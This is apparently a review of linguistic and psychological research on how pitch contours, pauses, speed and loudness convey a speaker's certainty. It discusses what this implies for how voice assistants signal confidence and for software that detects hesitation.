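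On balance, listeners seem to take a single fall-rise more readily as a hint that the stronger statement is false than as a sign that the speaker doesn't know whether it is true. An assistant could therefore mislead a user who asks "Is the clinic open all weekend?" when it has found only the Saturday hours. If it says "It's open on Saturday" with a fall-rise to signal that it lacks the Sunday hours, the user may well conclude that the clinic is closed on Sunday, though the assistant found no evidence of that. Saying "I couldn't find the Sunday hours" would avoid this.

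Hedges can be as ambiguous as contours. In *Individual strategies for resolving lexical and prosodic cues to certainty*, de Marneffe, Dickerman and colleagues (2019) point out that "I think it's a tiger" can express a belief the speaker will not vouch for, or soften a correction to someone who has just said it was a lion. They asked listeners directly how certain such speakers were and, as their title indicates, individuals differed in how they combined the words with the contour.

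Sostarics tested whether a fall-rise brings a stronger word to listeners' minds. Participants heard a sentence, then quickly decided whether a string of letters on a screen was a word. If people recognise "ecstatic" faster than usual after hearing "She was happy", the sentence has probably brought it to mind. Fall-rises with an H* accent sped up recognition of the stronger word, but those with the scooped L*+H accent did so less. Yet all versions of the fall-rise made the scalar inference more likely. The inference therefore probably depends on more than how strongly the contour brings the stronger word to mind, the factor Göbel and Wagner's theory would use to explain it. Sostarics suggests that the accents affected recognition differently because they also tend to differ in pitch range.

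### Rises and unfinished business

Listeners may hear a rise as a sign of an unreliable speaker or of an unfinished conversation. Lai studied cue words, the short responses people use to manage a dialogue, and varied whether they were spoken with a rise. Listeners' judgements suggested that a rise reflects the speaker's difficulty in fitting new information into what they already believe. If someone answers "The office has moved to Leeds" with a rising "okay", the rise may show that they find the news hard to reconcile with their train ticket to York, without making them any less credible. The word also limits how far the contour can change the interpretation.

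In *Perceiving surprise on cue words*, Lai (2009) examined "right" and "really" in recorded conversations and then asked listeners how surprised or questioning each one sounded. A wide pitch range was the best cue to surprise on both words, but it made only "really" sound more like a question. A listening test on one word may therefore not predict the results for another.

Lai's dissertation, *Rises all the way up* (2012), draws on recordings and listening experiments to propose that a final rise signals that the dialogue has not yet reached a good stopping point. Whether listeners hear uncertainty depends above all on how the utterance relates to the question at hand. Lai also warns that each situation has its own baseline. A reply that barely answers the question might sound hesitant even with a fall, and an experimenter who tested only the rise would attribute the hesitancy to the contour.

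Speakers use more rises when they have to coordinate. *Interpreting Final Rises* (Lai, 2014) compared British speakers chatting about a topic with speakers doing a map task, in which one person describes a route for another to follow. The map task contained more rising features, mostly on instructions and affirmative replies. The person describing the route can see it, so they are more plausibly using rises to check that the other person is keeping up than to express doubt. An assistant that gives directions one turn at a time is in the same position, and users could reasonably hear its rises the same way.

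Apparent effects of pitch may also be effects of timing. Tomlinson and Fox Tree separated the pitch of uptalk from its timing. Listeners rated speakers who drew out their sounds as more uncertain, but the ratings were unrelated to the rising pitch. If speakers stretch a final syllable when they raise its pitch, an experimenter who does not control the timing may mistake an effect of length for an effect of pitch. In a second experiment, people listened for a particular word in the next utterance, and the timing also changed how the rise affected their listening.

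Jeong's listeners, in contrast, rated rising statements as less certain than falling ones. Jeong altered recordings of six American speakers to produce a falling statement, three different rising statements and a yes-no question. Listeners typed what they had heard, to show that they had understood it, and then chose the most likely interpretation. The two studies' results may differ because people often stretch a final syllable when they raise its pitch, so listeners may be responding to the length unless the experimenter controls the timing. The studies also used different sentences, which on Lai's account could be enough to change the result.

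The experiments by Sostarics on statements and questions controlled pitch more closely. He replaced the pitch contours of recorded sentences, such as "Molly's from Branning", with artificial ones that varied in small steps. He changed how high the accent was, how high the sentence ended and when the pitch started to move, and listeners decided whether the speaker was telling or asking. Jeong had used steepness to distinguish questioning rises from assertive ones, and this design let Sostarics separate the factors that contribute to it. A rise of 6 semitones is twice as steep over 100 milliseconds as over 200, even though it starts and ends at the same pitches. A lower start or a higher end also makes a rise steeper.

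The ending pitch was the strongest cue. *Pitch Accent Variation and the Interpretation of Rising and Falling Intonation* (Sostarics and Cole, 2023) reports three listening studies in which the accent did not contribute to an assertive reading. An engineer who doesn't want a synthetic voice to sound as if it is asking should therefore check where the pitch ends before adjusting anything else. But a "telling" response does not measure confidence, because people can tell somebody something tentatively. Sostarics later added "other" as a third option and let people explain their answers, and some of them described an extra nuance or a different purpose.

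### The contours speakers choose

The standard notation allows five pitch accents, two phrase accents and two boundary tones, which makes 20 possible contours from the last accent onward. According to Sostarics, there is surprisingly little evidence that English speakers distinguish all 20. Some pairs are hard to hear or produce as different. A single speaker may vary a good deal when aiming for one contour, but produce only small differences between two that are separate in the theory.

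*Toward a Bestiary of the Intonational Tunes of English* (Wagner, 2018) reports joint work with Goodhue that used scripted dialogues to test which contours speakers choose when their goal is to contradict someone, imply something indirectly or express incredulity. Speakers favored the fall-rise for indirect implications, as the theories predict. For contradictions, they favored the Contradiction Contour, which starts high, drops and rises at the end. Ronai and Göbel illustrate this contour with a television example in which a man who hears that his balloons won't last until New Year's replies, "Those aren't for New Year's!"

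Speakers also contradicted people in other ways, including a fall with the emphasis on "is" or "isn't" and a falling contour that nobody had described before. In Ronai and Göbel's speaking experiment, some participants said mild answers such as "She was happy" with a contour shaped like the Contradiction Contour but less exaggerated. It sounded more like a concession than a contradiction. Other people who listened to it did not draw significantly more scalar inferences than they did from a fall. This contour and the fall-rise both end with a rise, so the end of the contour alone does not determine the effect.

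Most surprisingly, Wagner and Goodhue's speakers nearly always expressed incredulity with the ordinary rise of a yes-no question. They almost never used the scooped fall-rise, which linguists had described as the contour for incredulity.

### From uncertainty to incredulity

The scooped fall-rise became associated with incredulity partly through a 1992 listening experiment in which Hirschberg and Ward tested what tells listeners whether a speaker is uncertain or incredulous. According to Shelly's (2007) summary for a phonetics reading group, listeners heard synthesised sentences and chose one of the two meanings. Hirschberg and Ward varied the duration, loudness, pitch range and spectral characteristics (which are related to voice quality). A larger pitch range led listeners to choose incredulity, and a smaller one led them to choose uncertainty. Dilley and Brown (2007) describe the size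 of the pitch movement as the most significant of these factors.

A speaker who says "It's on Tuesday" with this contour and a modest peak may be wondering whether Tuesday is the right answer. If the peak is much higher, the speaker may be objecting that nobody could have put it on a Tuesday. Both versions have the same ToBI label. The meaning probably changes because a wide pitch range suggests involvement, and people tend to be more involved when they can't believe something than when they aren't sure of it. Lai's finding that pitch range is the best cue to surprise is consistent with this explanation.

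However, the experiment allowed only two answers, so a listener who heard politeness, or a hint about something else, still had to choose uncertainty or incredulity. The result shows that pitch range can separate these two meanings when listeners are given both as options, but not that they would think of either unprompted. Since Wagner and Goodhue's speakers hardly ever chose this contour to express disbelief, listeners may not hear the incredulous version often.

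Enlarging a doubtful contour in a synthetic voice does not make the voice sound more doubtful. Someone who wanted an assistant to sound 40% sure instead of 60% might enlarge its fall-rise, but past some point the assistant would start to sound astonished at its own answer. An "expressive" setting that widens the pitch range of everything the assistant says could accidentally have the same effect.

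### Irony without a contour of its own

Irony can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In *Is There an Ironic Tone of Voice?* (2005), Bryant and Fox Tree concluded that irony has no particular tone, although people often say they recognise it by one. They compared spontaneous ironic remarks from talk radio with sincere remarks from the same programmes. The only acoustic difference they found was in how much the loudness varied, and only among the clearest examples. They also filtered the recordings so that listeners could hear the melody but not the words, and asked for ratings of emotional and linguistic qualities. Listeners did not use a set of vocal cues for irony separate from those for other judgements. Bryant and Fox Tree concluded that people combine whatever cues they have, including what they know about the situation.

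Cheang and Pell reached a different result in *The Sound of Sarcasm* (2008). They asked English speakers to say simple sentences sarcastically, humorously, sincerely and neutrally, and had other people check that the recordings conveyed the intended attitude. The sarcastic versions had a lower average pitch than all the others. They also had less pitch variation and a noisier voice than the sincere versions.

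The two results are compatible if people exaggerate when someone asks them to be sarcastic. Rockwell had found something similar in *Lower, Slower, Louder* (2000). With the words filtered out, listeners could tell posed sarcasm from sincere speech, but they could not do the same for spontaneous sarcasm. A high score with actors is therefore a poor guide to how well people detect irony in conversation, where the speaker has no need to make it audible if the words or the situation already give it away. (A person who looks out at a downpour and says "Lovely weather" can use almost any tone.)

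The cues also vary by language. In 2009, Cheang and Pell reported that Cantonese speakers raised their average pitch for sarcasm, whereas English speakers lowered it. Two years later they played recordings in both languages to English and Cantonese listeners who did not know the other language. Listeners recognised sarcasm in their own language but scored close to chance in the unfamiliar one, although they did relatively better with the other attitudes. This suggests that speakers of all languages do not share a single ironic melody.

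None of this work identifies a contour specific to irony. Low average pitch and reduced variation describe a whole utterance, which can still end in a fall or a rise. They are also ambiguous, because the Frequency Code associates low pitch with authority. Someone who says "That'll definitely work" in a low, flat voice may be completely sure or completely unconvinced, and a listener who didn't know the speaker's opinion of the plan would find it hard to tell which.

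### Why an inference rate is not a probability

The percentages in these experiments are shares of answers, not degrees of belief. After a fall-rise, 62.5% of answers were "yes", meaning that the winner was not ecstatic, but this figure does not measure how strongly anybody believed it. Out of 100 answers, about eight more were "yes" after a fall-rise than after a fall. Those eight could come from people whose belief moved from 49% to 51%, just enough to change a forced answer, or from people who became almost certain. Other people's beliefs may have shifted considerably without changing their answers. De Marneffe and Tonhauser's seven-point ratings are not probabilities either.

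Experimenters could fix this part by asking for percentages or bets. The scripts are harder to fix. Emma's winner is fictional, so there is no fact about whether she was ecstatic, and the man who says "She was happy" knows nothing about her. Listeners can agree or disagree about what he meant, but nobody can score them as right or wrong about how much he knew. That would require speakers to answer real questions that they might get wrong.

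## Recordings of speakers: how far a human voice reveals what its owner knows

Unlike those scripts, quiz questions test what speakers know, and speakers can also report how sure they felt. Users judge an assistant's voice with habits they formed by listening to people, so it matters whether those habits work on people.

### Rises, delays and "uh" in quiz answers

In 1993 Smith and Clark asked people 40 factual questions aloud. They then rated how sure they were that they would recognise the right answer to each question if they saw it, which is called the feeling of knowing, and took a multiple-choice test on the same questions. When people had a weaker feeling of knowing, they answered more slowly, ended more often on a rising pitch, and added more fillers and face-saving remarks, according to *Audiovisual cues to uncertainty* by Swerts, Krahmer and colleagues (2003).

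Swerts and colleagues repeated the procedure in Dutch with 20 staff and students at Tilburg University, who could not see the questioner and competed for a small prize. One question was who illustrated *Jip en Janneke*, a famous Dutch children's book. One response was "Fiep Westendorp", and another was "uh Fiep Westen-dorp", with a short pause inside the surname. Without consulting the ratings, labellers marked each of the 800 responses for a delay, a filled pause and a high ending. The table shows the average feeling of knowing, on a scale of 1 to 7, with and without each cue.

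| Cue | Answers with it | Answers without it | "I don't know" with it | "I don't know" without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 5.24 | 6.54 | 3.81 | 2.40 |
| Filled pause | 5.79 | 6.50 | 5.00 | 2.64 |
| High ending | 6.08 | 6.43 | 4.00 | 2.85 |

(The published tables seem to have their "present" and "absent" headings swapped. The figures above follow the paper's text, which agrees with Smith and Clark.)

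Speakers' feeling of knowing was only about a third of a point lower for answers with a high ending, but 1.3 points lower for answers with a delay. The effect of the rise may look smaller than it is because the labellers could not reliably tell question intonation from list intonation and counted both.

All three cues mean the opposite when people say they don't know. Someone who says "no idea" at once is sure that the answer isn't in their memory, but someone who says "uh... no, I don't know" has probably searched for it and half expects to recognise the name. A delay therefore seems to reflect the search, and whether it suggests doubt or knowledge depends on what the speaker says next.

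A feeling of knowing is also not quite the same as confidence in an answer, since a person can give the wrong capital of Switzerland and still expect to recognise the right one. Speakers who answered wrongly gave an average feeling-of-knowing rating of 5.29, not far below the 6.55 of those who answered correctly.

Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, replicated Smith and Clark's results and then played the recorded responses to listeners, who judged how much the speakers knew. Listeners gave lower ratings to answers with rising intonation or a longer delay, and higher ratings to a late "I don't know". They thus used the same cues that speakers produce, and in the same directions.

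### Feeling sure and being right

People who know an answer usually also feel sure of it, so a quiz can't easily show whether the voice reflects the knowledge or the feeling. Goupil and Aucouturier (2021), in *Distinct signatures of subjective confidence and objective accuracy in speech prosody*, separated the two with a task in which people often have to guess. A computer flashed a nonsense word such as "bazin" for 16 milliseconds, then covered it with a mask of symbols 16, 50, 83 or 116 milliseconds after the word had appeared. Longer delays let people see more of the word. Participants then saw two words, such as "bazin" and "bizan", and said aloud the one they thought had appeared. They rated how well they had seen the flashed word and, from 1 to 4, how confident they were. Forty people each did this 256 times, producing 9,033 usable recordings.

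The timing of the mask determines how much visual evidence the speaker had, the word they say shows whether they were right, and the rating measures their confidence. Goupil and Aucouturier put evidence, accuracy and confidence into one statistical model, which estimates the effect of each while holding the other two constant.

Right answers were slightly louder, and confidence made no reliable difference to loudness once the statistical model took accuracy into account. More confident speakers took longer to say the word. Earlier studies had linked confidence with faster speech, and the time pressure in this task may explain the reversal.

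How pitch related to confidence and accuracy depended on the part of the word. The researchers divided each recording into 20 equal slices. From the fifth slice to the eleventh, pitch was higher when speakers were confident and also when they were right. In the last five slices, pitch varied only with confidence, and was lower when speakers were more confident. A final fall is therefore evidence that a speaker believes the answer, but not that the answer is right.

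Doubtful answers dipped and then rose in pitch, much like an English fall-rise. The doubt was about the fact itself, unlike in most of the linguists' examples. But the speakers were apparently French and were saying isolated nonsense words, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

The participants were alone, with nobody to persuade or save face in front of. Hirschberg's Maxim of Pitch is a norm about what speakers wish to convey, so it does not easily explain why their pitch fell. Perhaps people keep their conversational habits when they talk to a microphone.

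The effects are tiny, though. Each step up the confidence scale lowered the final pitch by about 0.03 standard deviations, for a total of less than 0.1 from the bottom of the scale to the top. This difference is detectable when averaged over thousands of recordings, but in a single answer it will usually be too small to distinguish from other variation in pitch.

Goupil and Aucouturier measured how much a single recording reveals by training a program to classify spoken answers using their pitch, loudness and duration. The program gave each new recording the majority label among the most similar earlier ones. They gave it equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would score about 50%. At telling right answers from wrong ones, the program scored 60.2% when speakers had rated their confidence 4 and 54.6% when they had rated it 3. It was not reliably above chance for the two lowest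 ratings, and its score across all ratings was 54.5%. It did little better at telling confident answers from doubtful ones, scoring 56.3%.

The program could pick out some of the errors among answers rated 4, so Goupil and Aucouturier conclude that the voice carries information about accuracy that the speaker isn't aware of. But a four-step scale is coarse. A speaker may rate two answers 4 while feeling slightly surer of one, and the program may have detected that difference.

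Even taken at face value, 60% accuracy is of little practical use. Suppose a speaker gives 100 fully confident answers, of which 90 are right, and the program correctly classifies 60% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. It will flag 6 of the 10 wrong answers and 36 of the 90 right ones, so only one in seven flagged answers will be wrong.

The contrast between sure and unsure answers was greater in people who were better at the task, but unrelated to how overconfident they were. The researchers therefore suggest that a voice may be a better guide than explicit ratings to whether an overconfident person is right. That seems optimistic, because they compared each speaker's sure answers with the same speaker's unsure ones, and a person who feels sure of nearly everything will end nearly every answer at a low pitch, including the wrong ones.

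### Speakers who sound surer than they feel

In *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech*, Pon-Barry and Shieber (2011) compared how certain speakers felt with how certain they sounded to listeners. Twenty native English speakers read sentences aloud and filled a gap in each from a set of options. For "Take the red line to ___", the options were "South Station" and "Downtown Crossing". The options appeared 1.5 seconds before a beep told them to speak. Other sentences tested vocabulary with words as rare as "spoffish", and in five of them none of the options fitted well. After each sentence, the speakers rated their certainty from 1 to 5. Five listeners, who knew neither the questions nor the options, rated how certain the speakers sounded in the recordings.

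Speakers rated their own confidence at 2.6 on average, while listeners rated it at 3.5. Listeners rated the speaker more than one point too high in 41% of the 600 recordings and more than one point too low in only 8%. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.42, so they shared about 18% of their variance.

The gap in the averages may exaggerate the mismatch, because a rating of 3 may not mean the same thing to speakers and listeners. People may also sound surer when they read a sentence than when they compose one. The correlation is stronger evidence, since it would not change if listeners used higher numbers throughout.

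Pon-Barry and Shieber also reduced both scales to "certain" and "uncertain", with 3 counting as certain. On this measure, speakers sounded the way they felt in 64% of recordings. Some sounded very certain, like radio broadcasters, even when they felt uncertain, while others had a meek manner and sounded uncertain when they were sure. Listeners could learn to allow for this in a friend's voice, but not in a stranger's or in a synthetic voice they are trying out for the first time.

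About 65% of the wrong answers that sounded certain came from speakers who felt uncertain. Fewer came from speakers who were sincerely mistaken. The assistant equivalent of the uncertain speakers is a model with low internal confidence and a firm voice.

The speakers' voices were also a less accurate predictor of their certainty than whether their answers were right. A program using 20 measurements of pitch, loudness and timing correctly classified speakers as certain or uncertain 66.3% of the time. A program using only the correctness of the answer was accurate 72.5% of the time. Combining correctness, the listeners' impression and the voice measurements raised the figure to 75.3%.

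The more silence a recording contained, the less certain the speaker sounded. This correlation (−0.64) was the strongest, compared with −0.13 for pitch range and nearly zero for average pitch. None of the 20 measurements isolated a rise at the end, so the final contour may still matter. But in the Dutch quiz, where the labellers did mark the ending, delays were also associated with larger differences in speakers' ratings than rises were.

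### Software that listens for doubt

Engineers now build some of these cues into software that monitors speakers. Keelawat, Wohn and colleagues (2026), in *ArguScale*, describe a system that helps instructors follow several online student discussions at once. It looks for uncertainty in four steps:

1. It discards the utterance if the transcript reads as a question.
2. It finds the median F0 of the voiced parts.
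3. It finds the 95th percentile, a level that the F0 exceeds only 5% of the time.
4. It flags the utterance if the second figure is at least 4 semitones above the first.

Because the comparison is within the utterance, the system does not need to know the student's usual pitch.

Keelawat and colleagues tested the rule on 1,264 utterances from ten groups. It flagged every utterance their annotators had marked as uncertain, but about 23% of its flags were false alarms. Some came from students who habitually raise their pitch near the end of an utterance.

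The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had defined an uncertainty cue as a marked upward movement in pitch. The accuracy test used the annotators' labels, not the students' own ratings, so it shows that the software and the annotators largely agreed about pitch but can't show that the students were unsure. The rule also ignores where in the utterance the peak falls, so a student who says "It's definitely on WEDNESDAY" with a strong accent on the day could trigger it.

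ArguScale detects hesitation separately, by looking for at least two fillers, long pauses or drawn-out stretches in one turn. About 20% of those flags were false alarms, some of them on students who were less fluent in English and used fillers and pauses throughout. *The Sound of Learning*, a student thesis, reports that prosody revealed more about learners' performance in their native language than in a second one. A system that adjusts its explanations to how sure a user sounds could therefore keep simplifying them for someone who understands the subject but is searching for an English word.

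More elaborate systems do not necessarily use pitch well. In *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition*, Martins, Pisaia and colleagues (2026) trained a program on the sound and transcripts of videos of people answering questions. They scored it by macro-F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect result. Adding 18 measurements based on research into vocal uncertainty, including the slope of the pitch at the end, lowered the score from 0.705 to 0.636. The program already had general information about pitch and loudness, so the new measurements may have added mostly noise. The score rose to 0.710 when the researchers also included the type of question and measures of hedging and mixed feelings in the wording.

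Their final system scored 0.7455 and came third in a competition. The winner, which also used visual input, scored 0.7959. The labels covered ambivalence as well as hesitancy, so the task was broader than detecting doubt about a fact. For example, someone who knows what smoking does but can't decide whether to quit would count as ambivalent.

### When pitch also distinguishes words

English, Dutch and French speakers can raise or lower the pitch at the end of a word without turning it into another word. Speakers of a tonal language can't do this as freely. The Wuxi dialect of eastern China has eight tones, including a flat tone and a contour tone that dips slightly and then rises. A listener who hears a rise has to work out whether it is part of the word or expresses the speaker's attitude.

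Linguists describe two ways of combining a tone with the melody of a sentence. A speaker can shift the whole tone, or complete it and then add a fall or rise. In *Segmental and suprasegmental encoding of speaker confidence in Wuxi dialect vowels*, Ji, Hu and Jiang (2022) examined how speakers do this when expressing confidence. Four speakers answered the question "What is the word?" with "This word is 'X'", where X was a single vowel or diphthong in one of two tones. They spoke as if they were 100% certain in one block, and as if they had a 50% chance of being right in another.

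On the flat tone, the speakers used a higher average pitch when acting unsure than when acting sure. On the contour tone, there was no reliable difference. They spoke louder when acting sure on both tones, although the difference was smaller on the contour tone. They also raised the vowel's first formant, a resonance that depends mainly on tongue height, when acting sure.

Speakers might plausibly leave their average pitch unchanged on a tone that already requires them to move their pitch. But Ji and colleagues measured pitch over the steady part of each vowel, so they could have missed a rise added after the tone was complete. The speakers were also acting confident, and not very convincingly. Sixteen listeners rated the confident versions 4.57 out of 7 on average and the unconfident ones 3.93. The difference in average pitch on the flat tone may come from acting, since Goupil and Aucouturier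 found no such difference between the confident and doubtful answers of people who were really guessing.

A detector with a fixed threshold would have another problem in Wuxi. The contour tone raises the pitch even on a word the speaker is certain of, so a rule like ArguScale's might flag a word because of its tone rather than the speaker's doubt.

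## Listening tests: what sounds sure and what persuades

A speaker can sound certain with or without knowing the answer, so researchers also study how certain a voice sounds separately from what the speaker knows. In natural recordings, it is difficult to tell which vocal cues create the impression of certainty because they tend to occur together. A speaker who feels sure may talk faster, leave shorter pauses and end on a low pitch, and a listener could be responding to any of these. Researchers can separate the cues by altering them with a computer.

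### Working backwards from listeners' choices

Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, used reverse correlation to find what makes a voice sound certain. They made thousands of random variations and inferred the pattern from listeners' choices, rather than deciding in advance how certainty should sound.

1. They recorded a man and a woman saying invented two-syllable words such as "bazin" and "vizou". They flattened the pitch and gave every word the same loudness and a length of 480 milliseconds.
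2. At five points in each word, they changed the pitch, loudness and speed at random and independently of one another. A typical pitch change was about a semitone up or down.
3. They played two random versions of the same word in the same voice, and the listener chose the one that sounded more certain. Each listener did this for 880 pairs.
4. For each listener, they averaged the chosen versions, averaged the rejected ones and calculated the difference at each point in the word.

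If the pitch at the end of the word doesn't matter to a listener, the chosen and rejected versions will have about the same average pitch there. If the chosen versions instead end 0.1 semitones below the flat starting pitch on average and the rejected ones end 0.1 above it, the difference is −0.2 semitones, which shows that this listener associates a lower ending with certainty. The other random changes mostly cancel out over hundreds of pairs.

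Nineteen French listeners completed the experiment. A voice sounded certain to them when its pitch fell, when it was louder (especially near the start of the word) and faster overall, and when its pitch and speed varied less. Neither the average pitch of the whole word nor its average loudness made a reliable difference.

The low ending matches what Goupil and Aucouturier found when people made real guesses, but the speed does not, because confident speakers in that task took longer to say the word. Listeners may therefore hear certainty in fast speech, even though confident speakers don't always talk fast.

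### Certainty and honesty

In another session a week apart, the same listeners heard the same pairs and chose the speaker who seemed to be lying. Voices that sounded honest had almost the same profile as voices that sounded certain. Goupil and colleagues found no significant difference between the two profiles in pitch, loudness or speed, although nineteen listeners are too few to rule out a modest one. Pitch affected perceived certainty most clearly at the very end of the word and perceived honesty most clearly in the middle.

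Individual choices also overlapped only in part, with listeners picking the same version as both certain and honest in 61.4% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Listeners were not fully consistent even when answering the same question twice. When the researchers secretly repeated some pairs within a session, people made the same choice 69.9% of the time for certainty and 66.3% for honesty. If they had used the same standard for both questions, agreement between the sessions should have been about 68%. The week between sessions could explain some of the shortfall.

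The two judgements differed much more sharply when listeners were given a context. The researchers applied the profiles to some of the original recordings and played the results to 40 new listeners. Half believed they were hearing answers to a task of varying difficulty, and rated how certain the speaker was. Seventeen of these 20 gave higher ratings to the certain and honest profiles, and nobody did the reverse. The other 20 believed they were hearing poker players who might be bluffing. Eight of them heard the doubtful delivery as the lie, seven heard the sure delivery as the lie, and five showed no clear preference. Two people can therefore find a voice equally confident even though only one of them becomes suspicious of it.

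Listeners knew little about how they made these judgements. When the researchers asked the French listeners how someone who is certain speaks, most said with a lower voice, although that cue had made no reliable difference in the first experiment. They disagreed on whether such a person's pitch falls or rises. A company that asked users which vocal features make an assistant sound sure could easily change the wrong one.

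### Other languages and a test of memory

English and Spanish speakers with no exposure to French rated the same recordings much as the French listeners had. So did a mixed group of 12 that included speakers of Japanese, Marathi and Mandarin. Goupil and colleagues suggest that the profile is a natural sign of mental effort, as shivering is a sign of cold. Effort may disturb the usual decline in pitch and loudness over a phrase. Speakers can also produce the profile on purpose, without the effort.

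The results across languages are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. English, Spanish and French all commonly use falling pitch on statements, so their speakers could have learned the association from similar speech habits. The researchers want tests with speakers of tonal languages and of dialects that often use rising pitch on statements. Using isolated invented words also removes most of the other meanings a rise can have. Listeners have no context for hearing "vizou?" as a request for confirmation or the start of a list, so doubt is one of the few interpretations left.

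Goupil and colleagues had first given the 40 French listeners a memory test that did not mention tone of voice, before asking them about certainty or honesty. People heard six invented words and then had to recognise one of them among three on a screen. They did slightly better, and responded about 0.05 seconds faster, when the speaker had said the word with a doubtful or dishonest profile. Tone of voice therefore affected people who had no reason to attend to it. This may be simply because an unusual delivery attracts attention, even if listeners don't judge the speaker to be unsure.

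### Actors, neutral voices and mixed messages

Sentences give listeners much more information than invented words do. In a summary of his research with Marc Pell at McGill University, Jiang describes more than 3,600 recordings by six actors and public speakers. The speakers tried to sound confident, nearly confident, unconfident or neutral, helped by opening phrases such as "I'm confident", "most likely" and "perhaps". The researchers could cut these phrases so that listeners heard the tone without the verbal clue.

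Sixty listeners gave the unconfident recordings an average confidence rating of 2.3, the nearly confident ones 3.5, the neutral ones 4.0 and the confident ones 4.5. A speaker who expresses no particular attitude already sounds fairly sure, and an assistant that reads every statement in a neutral voice may well sound fairly sure too.

A confident voice may not be more believable than a neutral one. In a 2017 article for McGill, Fine describes a brain-scanning experiment in which 26 people heard simple statements such as "She has access to the building" and rated how believable the speaker sounded. Confident voices scored well above doubtful ones, but neutral voices scored highest, perhaps because the actors' confidence sounded a little forced.

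According to Jiang, the confident recordings were quieter than the unconfident ones, with lower and flatter pitch, faster speech and less change in loudness. Most other research has found that confident speakers are louder. Guyer, Briñol and colleagues (2021) report in *Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence* that a later analysis by Jiang and Pell found this too. The way researchers sort the recordings may partly explain the difference. They can group them by how confident the actor meant to sound or by how confident listeners thought the actor sounded, and the groups differ whenever an actor is unconvincing.

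Jiang and Pell also measured listeners' brain activity with electrodes on the scalp. Responses to confident and unconfident voices differed within about 200 milliseconds, or 100 when the sentence began with a phrase such as "I'm confident". Listeners had not heard the end of the sentence by then, so they must have been responding to something other than the final contour. Pon-Barry (2008), in *Prosodic manifestations of confidence and uncertainty in spoken language*, likewise concluded that signs of uncertainty also appear outside the word the speaker is unsure about. An assistant that changed only the last syllable of "It's on Tuesday" would leave earlier signs of uncertainty unchanged.

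When the words and the tone conflicted, listeners' brains responded differently depending on which sounded sure. "I'm confident" in a doubtful voice engaged areas that Jiang links to resolving conflicts. "Maybe" in a confident voice produced a later response in areas that he links to working out a speaker's hidden intentions. These interpretations of brain activity do not show whether people believed the words or the voice. A cascade produces the same conflict as the confident "maybe" if its synthesiser reads a hedge firmly.

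*Acoustic correlates of female confidence* reports that listeners judged women's confidence less accurately when the voice conflicted with what they knew about the world, and used vocal cues more accurately when they lacked the relevant knowledge. People who ask an assistant for a fact often lack that knowledge, but recognizing how confident a voice sounds does not help them if the confidence is misplaced.

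### Which cues matter most

The table compares three kinds of evidence. The last column draws on the review by Guyer and colleagues, which covers experiments with longer spoken messages as well as studies of how confident people talk.

| Cue | Random changes to single words | Actors' recordings | Research in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch movement | A fall sounds surer | Flatter when confident | A final fall sounds surer than a rise |
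| Average pitch | No reliable effect | Lower when confident | Lower sounds surer |
| Speed | Faster sounds surer | Faster when confident | Faster sounds surer |
| Loudness | A louder start sounds surer | Quieter in one analysis, louder in another | Louder when confident |
| Pauses | Not tested | Not reported | Fewer when confident |

The main disagreement is about average pitch. In experiments that Guyer and colleagues review, researchers digitally raised or lowered the pitch of a speaker's voice, and listeners rated the lower version as more confident. The random changes in Goupil and colleagues' experiment were smaller. The five changes within a word partly cancelled out, so its average pitch typically moved by only about half a semitone. But an earlier experiment with a similar method did find that lower pitch strongly affected judgements of dominance. Goupil and colleagues therefore think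 that average pitch suggests what kind of person is speaking, while pitch movement suggests the speaker's attitude to what they are saying.

Listeners' beliefs may also contribute. A person who fills in a questionnaire about a speaker has time to apply the common belief that deep voices are confident, while someone comparing 880 pairs of half-second words probably judges by the sound.

Hesitation, which was not one of the random changes, consistently makes speakers seem less knowledgeable. Ozer, Eskenazi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing others' knowledge through their speech disfluencies and gestures*, showed people videos of speakers giving directions. Fluent speakers seemed more knowledgeable than those who hesitated, and hand gestures made no significant difference. The researchers got the same result when they repeated the test with an actress to control her appearance, wording and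 intonation. Dolan (2025), in *Confident gestures fail to mask the uncertainty signaled by speech disfluencies*, gives the sample sizes as 42 and 43, which would make a small effect of gesture easy to miss.

However, their category of hesitation included repetitions and corrections as well as "um". Someone who changes "left" to "right" has shown uncertainty about the route itself, so the result is not purely about delivery. It does agree with Pon-Barry and Shieber's recordings, in which the amount of silence was much more strongly related to perceived certainty than pitch range was.

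The evidence suggests that hesitations matter most, followed by the final pitch movement and speed, then loudness, and lastly average pitch. This order is tentative because no experiment here varied all five by comparable amounts. A slight slowing will not outweigh a steep final rise in pitch, and a long silence before "Tuesday" may spoil a perfect final fall.

### From sounding sure to persuading

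A confident voice usually makes a speaker seem more credible. In *On How Vocal Cues Impact Dynamic Credibility Judgments*, Peng, Wang and Jiang (2025) created intermediate voices by blending recordings in different proportions, a method called morphing. They asked 52 people to judge speakers' credibility from neutral statements, and tracked how each person moved the mouse towards an answer. A curved path suggests that the person was drawn towards the other answer on the way. When the voice sounded more confident, people judged it more credible, answered faster and moved the mouse more directly. Morphing the voice's gender had no significant effect on credibility.

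In *How the Voice Persuades*, Van Zant and Berger (2019) examined whether people can use this deliberately. In their first experiment, 24 speakers read the same product review twice, once normally and once trying to persuade someone to buy the product. Other people then heard one reading and rated how likely they would be to buy the product and how satisfied they would be with it.

Persuasion often fails when people notice it, so Van Zant and Berger compared two explanations for why a persuasive tone might work. Listeners might not notice the attempt, in which case warning them should reduce its effect. Or the speaker might sound more confident, in which case a warning should make little difference. In the first experiment, half the listeners learned that the manufacturer had paid the reviewer. In the second, some speakers admitted that they were trying to persuade. Later experiments checked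 whether listeners could detect the attempt and whether the tone affected their choices as well as their attitudes.

The persuasive tone worked even when listeners detected it. It made speakers seem more confident without making them seem less sincere, and listeners inferred that they held their opinion more strongly. The speakers tended to talk louder and to vary their volume more. (In Jiang's recordings, confident voices varied their loudness *less*, so the second cue may depend on the kind of speech.)

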